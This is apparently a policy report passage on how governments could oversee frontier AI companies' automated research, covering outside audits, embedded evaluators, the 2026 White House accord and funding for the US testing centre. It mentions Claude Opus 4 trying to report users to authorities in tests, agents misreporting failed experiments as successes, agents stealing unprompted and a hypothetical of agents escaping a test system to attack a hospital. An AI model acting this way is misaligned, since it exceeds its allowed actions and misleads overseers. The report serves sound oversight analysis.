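METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, because its own tests suggested so and months of public use had produced no credible report of the model automating research in a dangerous field. METR would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's report. This is a serious problem for models that a company uses only internally. They have no record of public use, so the case for their safety depends on the company's own evidence, which METR found inadequate for Opus 4.6.

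The review took about seven weeks, from 6 March to 27 April, and did not cover Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model. Anthropic had the right to veto publication but did not use it, and it redacted nothing. METR expected Anthropic to correct the miscounted answer. A veto would at least have been noticeable, because Anthropic let METR say publicly that a review was under way.

METR recommended a larger and more neutral survey with an answer option for probabilities below 1%. It also wanted Anthropic to report more concrete evidence, such as data on algorithmic efficiency and research spending. METR's autumn study of Anthropic's acceleration used this kind of data.

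### Four ways to arrange a check

Governments can rely on reviewers invited by companies, require audits by accredited private firms, place private evaluators inside companies, or send their own inspectors. The dollar figures in the table are very uncertain estimates by Brundage and colleagues.

| Arrangement | Access | Speed | Cost | Risk of capture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invited outside review | Whatever the company agrees to share | Weeks or months, starting when the company chooses | About $300,000 to $600,000 for a limited review | High. The company picks the reviewer and need not invite it back |
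| Accredited private auditor | Set by a common standard or by law | Months for a thorough audit | $1 million or more, and several million a year for continuous work | High if the company chooses and pays the auditor, lower if someone else does |
| Embedded evaluators | Close to an employee's, with some exclusions | Can follow events as they happen | A permanent team, plus the company's staff time | Moderate. Evaluators work beside the people they assess and may depend on the company's goodwill |
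| Government inspectors | As broad as the law allows | Fast once in place, but slow to set up | Public salaries, training and secure facilities | Lower commercial dependence, but a risk of political misuse |

Invited review is the easiest kind of check to start, and it has already produced useful findings. But like voluntary reporting, it can miss the companies with the most to hide.

Brundage and colleagues want accredited auditors to make such checks routine. They propose four levels of assurance, which indicate how much a reader can rely on an audit. At the lowest level, auditors usually spend a few weeks on one system and take much of what the company says on trust. At the second level, they spend months examining computing records, interviewing staff across the company and repeating a sample of its tests. Such an audit should expose carelessness or cherry-picked results, but not a training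 run the company has hidden.

At the third level, auditors monitor a company continuously for years and can examine anything and review major decisions as they happen. The fourth level is meant to catch a company that is trying to deceive its auditors, and might be strong enough to verify an agreement between the United States and China. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought the third level might be feasible by early 2027 and the fourth by late 2027, if investment began soon.

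They recommend the lowest level for frontier AI in general and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. That is a realistic start, but a second-level audit, like a quarterly report, can soon go out of date. Officials would need something closer to the third level to learn quickly about large changes in automated research.

Private auditors also have a long-standing conflict of interest, because the companies they audit pay them. Enron and Wirecard collapsed after their auditors failed to stop major frauds, and Brundage and colleagues blame such failures on auditors' dependence on a few large clients. Financial auditing rules often treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. If an auditor's only clients were five frontier companies that paid equal fees, each would provide 20%. Brundage and colleagues therefore want urgent work on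 other ways to pay auditors, and a public oversight body that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. That body could test the quality of an audit by having a second team repeat it with the same access.

They prefer private auditors to government ones because governments struggle to hire and keep technical specialists, and because splitting the work limits how much power over AI any one institution holds. Governments would still set the minimum standards and punish negligent auditors.

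### Evaluators and inspectors on site

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. They could not see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic gave up any veto over METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices. It can still require narrow redactions, but METR can publicly dispute them without revealing what they cover.

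These terms are much better than those of the spring review, but they were hard to get. Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, according to a Reuters report carried by NDTV. Most evaluators still get worse terms than METR. For example, SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, has Anthropic's lowest tier of access and needs permission to publish.

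If agents designed a more efficient kind of model, METR's staff might see that progress had accelerated but be unable to examine the cause, because model architecture was excluded.

Six people is also a small team for the job. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argued that they would spend most of their time just keeping up with internal documents. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working on its main internal platform in August, or 5,000 for each evaluator. METR's team can still learn a lot by choosing what to investigate, but if it doesn't mention a subject, that doesn't mean there are no problems there.

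According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place permanent examiners in the largest banks. Krell thinks the comparison counts against Anthropic, because large banks get whole teams of examiners who rotate. In their paper on the intelligence explosion, Chan and colleagues suggest that policymakers consider placing independent auditors or supervisors inside some AI companies. They cite as models the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a federal bank supervisor, and the nuclear regulator.

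The nuclear precedent is stricter. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) keeps at least two resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant, and had about 150 in December 2022. They visit control rooms, read operators' logbooks, watch repairs and hear safety concerns from employees, sometimes at night or on weekends. The NRC started the programme in 1978, a year before the Three Mile Island accident.

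The NRC also tries to keep inspectors from getting too close to the people they inspect. Inspectors can stay at one plant for no more than seven years, must disclose existing relationships with its staff, and are discouraged from joining staff social events. AI evaluators need similar rules, probably with a much shorter limit, because the field is small and an evaluator may hope to work one day for the company they are evaluating.

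A federal rule published by FindLaw requires plant operators to give inspectors an office and "immediate unfettered access", equivalent to that of regular employees. On paper, this is close to what Anthropic has given METR. But Anthropic chose to give METR access, whereas a plant operator can't end its arrangement with inspectors.

NRC inspectors check nuclear plants against detailed federal safety requirements, but AI inspectors would have few substantive legal standards to check against. Until that changes, they could mostly just check whether a company follows its own policies. Banking may be a closer precedent in this respect, since bank examiners also have to judge whether managers understand complicated and changing risks.

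Governments wouldn't need many inspectors. Ten at each of five companies would be 50 people, a third of the NRC's resident force, although finding 50 with the right skills would be hard. Chan and colleagues warn that a government could abuse badly designed controls to slow research at every company but a favoured one. Inspectors who can only look and report pose much less of this risk than officials who can stop a training run.

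The most practical arrangement for now is to keep private evaluators on site, but by law guarantee them access and the right to publish, and require that the government receive a full copy of their findings. This would use existing expertise and prevent companies from ending the relationship. Government inspectors could join the evaluators as the state builds up its own staff.

### The White House accord

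The companies have already accepted the principle of outside checks. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's new name for AI. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its text at length. The signatories agree that every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely, and commit to four "layers of controls and audits":

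1. Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It also ensures that models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended, and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether they work as intended.
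4. An independent committee of the board oversees the process, receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditors, and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

The companies promise to do all this whether or not a law requires it. But the accord creates no new regulatory requirements, as Infosecurity Magazine reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. A company that dismissed its auditor would therefore break a public promise but not a regulation. Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

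The accord also doesn't establish a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method, according to Kumari in *US AI accord*. Instead, the signatories will meet regularly to write their own standards. Each company can therefore choose its auditor and negotiate how much the auditor sees. The auditor reports to the company's board, and none of the four layers requires anyone to publish the findings or send them to the government.

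The accord's list of areas does not include automated research, though the list is only illustrative. A bigger gap is that the accord requires the outside auditor to judge whether controls work "as intended", not whether they are good enough. An auditor who kept to that wording could have passed Anthropic's staff survey because the company carried it out as planned, even though METR's main objection was that the answers could not support the conclusion.

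Even so, legislators can build on the accord. Six companies have agreed in writing that outsiders should check their work and that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology evolves. Any such law should at least set minimum terms for access, require auditors to judge whether the controls are adequate, and give the government the full results.

### Redaction and the public's need to check

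Good access doesn't help the public much if the company then removes the evidence. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful in its autumn study. In a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish cited commercial sensitivity and the risk of speeding up other developers.

These reasons deserve different weight. Losing a commercial advantage mainly hurts Anthropic and its investors, and a government might reasonably decide that the public interest outweighs that harm. Helping every competitor to accelerate could hurt everyone. But the same passage will often be sensitive for both reasons, so outsiders can't tell which one led to the decision. Anthropic also had a financial stake in what METR published, because it was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time and investors care how long its rapid progress will last.

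The public most needs to check findings when experts disagree, as METR's staff did in this study. With the full evidence, outside economists and engineers might have spotted a mistake or settled an argument.

Giving the government confidential access could settle part of this. Brundage and colleagues propose giving the full audit report to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators, while the public gets a summary that the auditor has confirmed is fair. The FRONTIER Act has a similar rule on redacted safety documents.

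For a study like METR's, officials could read the unredacted report at the company's offices without taking copies. Companies considering a merger already use "clean teams", small groups who see the other side's secrets but stay out of decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict of interest. Officials could also have a second group of experts repeat the most important analysis. The officials would then publish a short statement on whether the full evidence supports the public conclusions, and whether anything redacted would change a reader's mind. Rivals would learn almost nothing from this, and the public would no longer depend on a single reviewer.

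If redactions in company reports had expiry dates, outside researchers could eventually test the companies' reasoning too. A training method worth hiding today may be common knowledge in 18 months, and the company would then release the redacted passage unless it showed that doing so was still dangerous.

Someone also has to settle disputes over what a company may remove from a report. METR can now object publicly to a redaction, but its readers can't judge who is right without seeing the missing text. Brundage and colleagues suggest arbitration. A government office with access to the full report could arbitrate, as long as it employs people who can tell a trade secret from an embarrassing result.

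## Building public technical expertise

The US government already employs some people with this expertise. In July 2026, Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, was head of AI safety at CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI centre. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* described the centre's technical talent as among the strongest in Washington, but found that its tests had little influence on the government's main AI decisions.

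Skilled staff are only one part of state capacity. An agency also needs computing power to run its own tests, access to models before release, legal authority to demand information, and direct contact with the officials who make decisions.

### What goes wrong without each part

An agency needs skilled staff because test results are easy to misread. Evaluators may have to read hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning to learn whether it solved a problem by brute force or failed because the question was flawed, according to IFP's May 2026 estimate of what the centre should cost. Officials who can't do this have to trust the company's interpretation.

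A model's performance also depends on its scaffolding, the software that gives it tools and organises its work. Testers find the best scaffolding by trial and error, which takes computing power. A team without enough computing power will stop early and underestimate the model. This matters especially for automated research, where officials may need to know what thousands of agents can do together over several days.

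Government experts sometimes lack access to the AI models they need to examine. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends America's critical infrastructure, still couldn't use Anthropic's Claude Mythos weeks after its release. Mythos was a large advance in AI's ability to carry out cyberattacks, so CISA was preparing defences against a tool it couldn't examine. For automated research, officials need more than access to the model. Testing it in a sealed environment can show them that it is able to design and run an experiment, but not whether the company already has thousands of copies doing so or who approves the results.

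Without legal authority, governments get only the access that companies are willing to give. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 report by Egan, Michaels and Withers for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), describes a frontier developer that reportedly received legal advice not to help the government test for chemical, biological and nuclear dangers, because doing so could lead to liability and regulation. Openness can also hurt a company's reputation. Anthropic was criticized for disclosing that Claude Opus 4 sometimes tried to report misbehaving users to the police or the press during tests, although several other companies' models were later found to do the same. Companies therefore have reasons to share less as their models become more dangerous.

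An agency with technical expertise can still be ignored. In 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The centre, which is part of that department, appears to have tested the model only days before it went offline, and its director reportedly received a briefing on the model's abilities. But according to Transformer, the decision resulted from a struggle for influence among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. A larger budget would have paid for better tests, but decision-makers could still have disregarded them. IFP therefore seems right to treat the centre's autonomy and its access to a senior official as more important than its size.

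### How the centre got here

The Biden administration founded the centre in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and shifted its focus towards national security and foreign AI. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, published the next month, recommended that the centre test frontier models for security risks, assess Chinese models, develop standards and bring experts into government. Those recommendations aren't legally binding, and no statute sets out the centre's duties.

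CAISI has nevertheless done a fair amount of work. In September 2025 it compared American models with those of DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, and found DeepSeek's more expensive to use and more vulnerable to some attacks. In May 2026 it announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. Developers often supplied versions with weaker safeguards or none, which let the testers see what a model could do if it didn't refuse.

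But 2026 was otherwise a bad year for the centre. In April the White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, after four days, partly because of the administration's hostility to Anthropic, his former employer. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months. In May the Commerce Department removed a description of the new testing agreements from its website without explanation, and in June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models. Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported in November that the centre still had no permanent leader, with the director of its parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), filling in.

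The new name, CAISSI, followed an executive order of 29 September. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), the order replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".

The centre's budget is tiny, at about $15 million in fiscal year 2026. Congress provided $10 million, and the rest was half of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. The loan covered only 2025 and 2026, which may be why the Associated Press put the budget at $10 million in November. The White House requested $27 million for fiscal 2027, but prepared that request before Anthropic released Mythos. The AI Security and Innovation Act, a House bill that would give the centre a basis in law, would provide only $20 million because of a spending ceiling.

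### What $84 million would buy

Outside proposals are much larger than the White House's request, and they come from people with different politics. Egan and colleagues recommend $59.2 million a year. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), founded by former Trump officials, recommends $50 million to $100 million, and IFP wants at least $84 million and 184 staff. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican who sponsors legislation on the centre, thinks it needs close to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

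IFP arrived at its figure by costing the tasks in the AI Action Plan:

| Work | Yearly cost |
|---|---|
| Building tests and standards | $24.6 million |
| Running the tests and tracking AI progress at home and abroad | $13.7 million |
| Sharing findings and working with industry and foreign standards bodies | $10.2 million |
| Bringing in leading researchers and joining outside research | $3.5 million |
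| Management, support staff, overheads, contracts and computing | About $32 million |

IFP also estimated that a minimal version of the centre would cost $26 million, close to the White House's request. It could run basic tests on new models and write baseline standards, but would have little capacity to work with industry or foreign partners, or to advise intelligence agencies on what to look for abroad.

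Roughly $5.7 million of the $84 million would go to computing under IFP's method. IFP assumes that each employee costs about $350,000 a year, including a salary of about $195,000. For 184 people that comes to about $65 million, or $71 million with a 10% allowance for overheads. IFP then adds 10% of the $71 million for outside contracts, or about $7 million, and 8% for computing.

That computing budget is probably far too small for overseeing automated research. In October the median OpenAI researcher used about $2,400 worth of agents a day, or $600,000 over 250 working days. At those prices, $5.7 million would support fewer than ten such researchers for a year. A single researcher at the 90th percentile, who used $23,000 a day, would exhaust the budget. The centre could borrow government supercomputers or accept free use of the companies' models, as METR does, but free use would make it more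 dependent on the companies it was testing.

This shortfall comes from the scope of IFP's estimate, which covers the AI Action Plan's tasks. Those are mostly about weapons, cyberattacks and foreign models. In August, IFP asked the centre to prepare for automated research as well, calling $84 million a minimum and expecting the extra work to cost substantially more.

IFP also wants the centre to post staff inside frontier companies, where they could learn about major research projects, internal deployments and how seriously people there take risk. Ten people at each of five companies would be more than a quarter of the 184. They would be expensive to replace, but this is probably the best use of scarce experts, because most of the facts about automated research are known only inside those companies.

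The centre would also advise on export controls and organise outside evaluators. It has begun organising evaluators. In October the company Scale published DualChem, a test of chemistry risks developed through a partnership with the centre, as reported in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

IFP's most unusual idea is for the centre to sign contracts with the AI companies. It could pay for computing power for their alignment teams, tools to control and verify AI systems, or better monitoring of agents. The aim is to make safety work cheaper for a company that would otherwise spend the money on capabilities. But $7 million divided among five companies is $1.4 million each, less than what three median OpenAI researchers would spend on agents in a year. Contracts of that size couldn't change a company's priorities, though they could buy useful information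 or a specific experiment. A company might also accept the money for work it already planned to do.

### Which agency does what

Many agencies already deal with some part of AI. IFP wants the White House to give each one a clear job, with the Commerce Department leading on frontier AI and CAISSI supplying expertise to the others.

| Agency | Proposed or natural role |
|---|---|
| Commerce Department | CAISSI tests models and advises other agencies, while other offices handle chips, export controls and industry analysis |
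| National Security Agency (NSA) | Helps companies protect their systems and tracks AI-driven cyber threats |
| Energy Department | Contributes nuclear expertise, secure testing and supercomputers |
| Centers for Disease Control and Prevention | Manages biological risks, using CAISSI's tests |
| CISA | Defends critical infrastructure, using CAISSI's tests |
| Treasury Department | Manages risks to banks and financial markets |

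The response to Mythos shows why governments need to settle agencies' roles in advance. The White House hurriedly assembled a task force, while the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank chief executives to an impromptu meeting. If roles had been clear, CAISSI would have tested the model and told the Treasury which attacks banks should expect.

Automated research doesn't fit neatly into this scheme, because it isn't itself a biological, financial or cyber risk, though it can produce one. If CAISSI doesn't watch it, no other agency is likely to. The NSA could help by sharing data on how much AI improves the productivity of its code-making and code-breaking, as IFP proposes. Officials would then have a measurement of AI's effect on difficult technical work that didn't come from an AI company.

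Some lawmakers would rather move the centre from Commerce to the Energy, War or State Department. Commerce exists to promote economic growth, which could conflict with warning that an American product is dangerous. The Energy Department has national security experience and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies. But it is also central to the Genesis Mission, which *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, a government website, describes as uniting 15 federal agencies, industry and the national laboratories to use AI in science. A move to Energy might therefore only replace one conflict of interest with another. Moving would also disrupt a small office for months, and Commerce has semiconductor and export control specialists whom the centre needs.

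### Watching automated research abroad

Reports from American companies won't cover what Chinese companies are doing. Without that knowledge, government officials can't judge how risky a slowdown at home would be.

IFP wants the NSA, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) to set up a joint organisation focused on Chinese technology. It would gather intelligence on Chinese AI companies' executives, lead researchers, computer systems, regulators and chip suppliers. Analysts across the intelligence agencies would get the raw material, including intercepted communications and reports from human sources, not just finished summaries. They could then warn the White House if Chinese AI development posed an imminent risk, if chips were evading export controls, or if a developer was breaking a promise about risk.

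IFP also recommends that the agencies hire AI specialists from private companies to interpret what they collect. An analyst who doesn't know which training methods are already common would struggle to tell whether a method described in an intercepted message is new.

Even with good sources, it will be difficult to estimate how far Chinese companies have automated their AI research. American officials often can't tell this about American companies, which aren't hiding from a hostile intelligence service. Spies might learn how many chips a Chinese company has without learning whether people or AI agents decide what to run on them. The government should expect rough estimates and be suspicious of any precise claim about China's automation level that supports a policy someone already wanted.

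Giving many analysts access to raw intelligence also increases the chance of a leak. Aggressive spying on Chinese developers could make it harder to reach the agreements with China that IFP also recommends, and IFP doesn't resolve that tension. The spying could partly offset this harm, because a government is more likely to sign an agreement if it can detect cheating.

The same agencies would help American companies protect their models and discoveries from foreign spies. IFP's suggestions include monitoring software, restricting who sees what, physical surveillance and feeding false information to thieves, including AI agents that steal without being told to. The Justice Department may already be responsible for part of this work. On 5 November it announced a task force to protect American AI from foreign states and criminals, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the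 Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). Companies need this protection, but surveillance meant to catch spies could also identify an employee who was preparing to report wrongdoing, so it should come with the whistleblower protections that Congress has yet to pass.

### The Super Intelligence Force

President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* reported that the force would answer directly to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) adds that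 Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members.

The Force has the direct access to decision-makers that CAISSI lacks. It could also settle arguments between departments, and Kupor could presumably make it easier for agencies to hire technical staff. But Trump described the Force's task as coordinating the government's effort to keep America ahead in AI and its dealings with companies, infrastructure providers, consumers and religious groups. That work is different from finding out what AI systems can do, and Trump announced no technical staff, testing budget or power to demand records.

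The Force and CAISSI could therefore help each other, with the Force taking the centre's findings to the president. The administration seems to have chosen a different approach. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, published on 12 October, describes a plan to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official attributed the plan to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. By November, Associated Press had learned that the White House had asked the centre's officials to report informally to one of its offices.

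This could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money, but it also makes it easier for political staff to soften a finding before anyone else sees it. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, worries that putting intelligence and defence officials in charge turns model safety into a matter of executive secrecy. Some secrecy is unavoidable, because a detailed test of whether a model can help build a weapon is itself dangerous. Most facts about automated research, such as how often people review an agent's work, could be published without that danger.

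### Britain and the European Union

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is the clearest example of what the American centre could become.

| | CAISSI | UK AI Security Institute | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | About $15 million in fiscal 2026 | About $88 million for fiscal 2026 | About $54 million to begin operations |
| Staff | Less than a third of AISI's | More than three times CAISSI's | More than 100 experts in late 2025 |
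| Powers over companies | None. Access is voluntary | No direct regulatory powers | Supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act |

The budgets for Britain and the EU come from Egan and colleagues. In July 2026, Transformer estimated that AISI had almost six times CAISI's funding, which is consistent with the British figure. The EU figure is a one-off sum, so it isn't directly comparable with the other two. IFP calculates that the United States would need to spend $850 million a year to match Britain's spending as a share of its government budget. That number is useful mainly for showing how small $84 million is, because testing a model doesn't cost more in a larger country.

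AISI's funding has produced visible results. Anthropic's published safety report on Mythos and Fable and OpenAI's on GPT-5.6 list several vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by CAISI, its American counterpart. CAISI may also have found some, since part of its work is classified. In September 2025, both companies had credited both institutes with finding weaknesses in their safeguards.

AISI has no regulatory powers, but it has influence partly because its leaders have other roles in government. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser. A former chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, became AISI's interim director in September 2025. The institute also works with the National Cyber Security Centre. Congress can't legislate these personal connections, but a president could give CAISSI's director a similar second job.

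The EU AI Office has more legal power than AISI. The AI Act lets the European Commission, which includes the office, demand documents from developers, test their models and fine them. But because EU law requires so little about internal models, the office may see less of the most important research than AISI does.

Both offices do work relevant to automated research. AISI has reported incidents similar to the Hugging Face break-in, though less serious. IFP wants national institutes to write joint guidelines for managing automated research and to build the technical means of checking compliance. Britain and the EU have reason to take part because most of the companies concerned are in the United States. American officials could benefit too, because if AISI can publish a warning that CAISSI can't, Congress may first learn of the problem from Britain.

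### Noticing, deciding and responding

Egan and colleagues divide a government's readiness into situational awareness, policy agility and incident response. Hiring evaluators provides only part of that readiness.

Situational awareness means noticing new capabilities and understanding what they imply. CAISSI's testing, company reports and whistleblowers contribute to it. Testing frontier models also gives officials some warning about other models, because foreign, cheaper and freely downloadable models usually acquire the same capabilities soon afterwards. For example, officials who learn that one company's agents can run research projects unaided can expect other developers' agents to do the same.

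Policy agility is the ability to change course quickly when the evidence changes. In a CNAS report, Egan and colleagues recommend a standing group on AI and national security, led jointly by the White House science office and the National Security Council, with contingency plans and regular reports to Congress. They proposed this months before Mythos, which left the White House to put together a task force in a few days. The reports would also give lawmakers CAISSI's main findings if the administration stopped CAISSI from publishing, a benefit Egan and colleagues could not have foreseen.

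To limit the damage from incidents, Egan and colleagues want CISA to update its emergency procedures with help from AI companies, and want companies, officials and nonprofits to rehearse their response together. They would also include AI companies in a planned centre where banks, utilities and others share warnings about AI-related attacks. After each serious incident, a review would establish what went wrong. FAS's *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* goes further and proposes that an enlarged CAISI coordinate the response to a crisis.

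Suppose agents escape from a company's test system at 2 a.m. and start attacking a hospital network. Officials with situational awareness would know what the agents can do, but the hospital also needs to know whom to call, and someone at the AI company must be able to shut the agents down. A rehearsal would be an easy way to find out whether the company's night staff had permission to do that. These measures would also help with ordinary cyberattacks, so they easily meet IFP's standard of being worthwhile even if the feared risks never appear.

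### Agencies that use AI themselves

Companies are using AI to do research faster, so officials who don't use it may fall further behind every month. AFPI (2026) argues that the government needs the talent and tools to deploy AI as well as to understand it. There are two good reasons to agree when it comes to overseeing automated research.

People who use agents every day learn what agents do badly. An official who has watched an agent confidently report a failed experiment as a success will ask better questions about a company's success rates. Officials also need AI to get through the material. Anthropic's agents produce tens of millions of records a week, and 184 people could read only a tiny sample of them unaided.

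Federal agencies are slow to buy AI tools. MeriTalk's *Commerce Positions National AI Center as Gateway for Federal AI Adoption* reports that Greg Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, complained in July about year-long procurement. OpenAI's last two Astra models came out about two months apart, so an agency that spends a year buying a model could receive one that OpenAI's own researchers stopped using long before. The Commerce Department hopes to shorten the process through its National AI Center in San Francisco, which opened in March to promote AI exports and now also introduces agencies to AI companies.

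Adopting AI creates a new dependence, though. If CAISSI used Claude to review Anthropic's records, a flaw in Claude could cause the model to miss evidence of that flaw. The centre should check each company with another company's model, and plant known errors to measure what its AI reviewers miss. It also needs some staff who can do the analysis without AI. A department that is trying to sell American AI abroad and buy it at home also has a commercial conflict of interest, and may not welcome a report that the product is unsafe.

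### Pay, and dependence on the companies

The most obvious objection to building public expertise is that the government can't afford the experts. In NIST's budget submission for fiscal 2025, the best-paid AI evaluation job paid $164,000. In November 2025, OpenAI was offering $200,000 to $370,000, plus shares, for jobs on its evaluation team. The gap is especially hard to close because people who can test a frontier model can usually earn even more helping to train one.

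NIST can pay senior scientists more than the normal civil service limit. Congress.wiki's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) describes a bipartisan Senate bill that would extend NIST's special authority to hire technical experts until 2035. FAS's *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* proposes a new federally funded research centre under the Commerce Department. Such centres work closely with agencies and can see government data, but federal pay scales don't apply to their staff. Another bill, the EPIC Act, would set up a foundation through which donors and industry could pay for fellowships. Funding from AI companies would raise the question of conflicts of interest.

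Christiano's presence at the centre suggests that some leading researchers will accept lower pay for important work. They are less likely to accept being ignored, forbidden to publish or dismissed within a week. Burns's removal probably harmed recruitment more than a modest pay gap does, and avoiding it would have cost no money.

Dependence on the companies is harder to fix. The companies decide which models CAISSI sees, and a centre that relies on their cooperation may hesitate to criticise them. Egan and colleagues therefore want a plan for compulsory testing and information sharing in case the voluntary system fails. The plan could use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president demand information from industry for national defence. The government used this power for 17 industry assessments between 2018 and 2024. Biden also used it to order AI developers to submit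 reports, but Trump cancelled the order in January 2025. Critics thought Biden had stretched a defence law to regulate peacetime business. The law's authorisation lapsed in September 2025 and had not been renewed by 1 November. A specific reporting law would be a much more secure basis for requiring companies to share information.

Voluntary access is still useful in the meantime, but the centre should publish which companies cooperate and what kind of access they give, so that refusing has at least some consequences.

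### Do private evaluators make the centre unnecessary?

Anthropic has let METR's staff work inside the company, and the companies that signed the White House accord have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, as CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports. Speaking to the Associated Press, Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology nonprofit, asked what role that leaves for government testing.

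The government's role in testing general abilities such as coding may be small. IFP assigned few staff to this testing because industry already does it well. But private evaluators usually can't use classified information about weapons or foreign intelligence. They also can't compare all the companies unless every company gives them access, which a company can later withdraw. Most importantly, METR can tell the public that Anthropic's research has accelerated, but it has no authority to decide what the government should do about it.

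For automated research, CAISSI should set common definitions, make sure that outside evaluators cover each company, and repeat a few of the most important analyses, rather than try to reproduce METR's work at every company. A small centre could do this, but it would still need people capable of doing the original work, because otherwise it couldn't recognise a poor evaluation.

### Political interference and concentrated power

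The events of 2026 show that political interference is a real risk. A permanent basis in law would make it harder for an administration to abolish the centre or quietly change its duties. The House bill would provide that basis, as would the Senate bill, which MeriTalk reports four senators introduced in February. Neither bill would stop a president from ignoring the centre's findings, and Congress would have to add explicit protection against dismissing the director for reporting unwelcome findings.

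Government technical offices face a trade-off between independence and influence. An office far from the White House can publish freely but may be ignored, while one inside it has the president's attention but may learn to avoid bad news. A reasonable compromise is to separate findings from advice. CAISSI's technical staff would decide what a test showed and send the result to Congress and the White House at the same time. Political officials would then decide what to do and would have to explain any disagreement.

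The last danger is that the centre becomes too powerful. IFP's version would test companies, place staff inside them, award them contracts and influence export controls. The Great American AI Act, a draft House bill that would authorise $100 million for the centre, would have it license the private organisations that audit AI companies. An administration that disliked one developer could combine these powers to test it harshly, deny it contracts and subject it to a hostile auditor. Anthropic would have reason to worry about this, given how Burns lost his job.

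Keeping the centre weak is a poor defence against this. The government restricted Mythos and Fable anyway, apparently with little regard for technical evidence, and a stronger centre might have made an arbitrary decision more embarrassing. Dividing the roles is safer. CAISSI could test models and advise, while another office awarded contracts to the companies and licensed their auditors. The centre also should not be able to stop a training run on its own. The Senate bill would require audits by the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, and by an inspector general. These audits could check whether the centre had given every company the same tests.

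## Setting risk thresholds and planning the response

A government with good reports and skilled staff still has to decide which findings call for action. A risk plan settles this in advance. It specifies an indicator to watch, the threshold for action, who decides whether a company has crossed it, what the response will be and when the response ends. If nobody has the job of deciding, the company and the government will argue over whether the threshold has been crossed. The company will also treat a response with no stated end as a ban and fight it.

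Most existing plans consist of if-then commitments, promises to take a stated action once a stated capability or risk level is reached. Anthropic made the first prominent one in 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, whose author helped METR develop the idea, describes such promises as "forcing functions". A company that can't train its next model without better security has a strong reason to improve it.

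Competition is the main weakness of these promises, because a company that pauses alone may fall behind. Early commitments could include "escape clauses", which free a company from its promise if a less careful rival is close to building a more capable model. But these clauses are most likely to apply in a close race, when the promise matters most. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy, partly because of competition. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and the company won't commit to the second unilaterally. A government can avoid much of this problem by applying the same threshold to every company in the country.

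### The guidelines IFP wants

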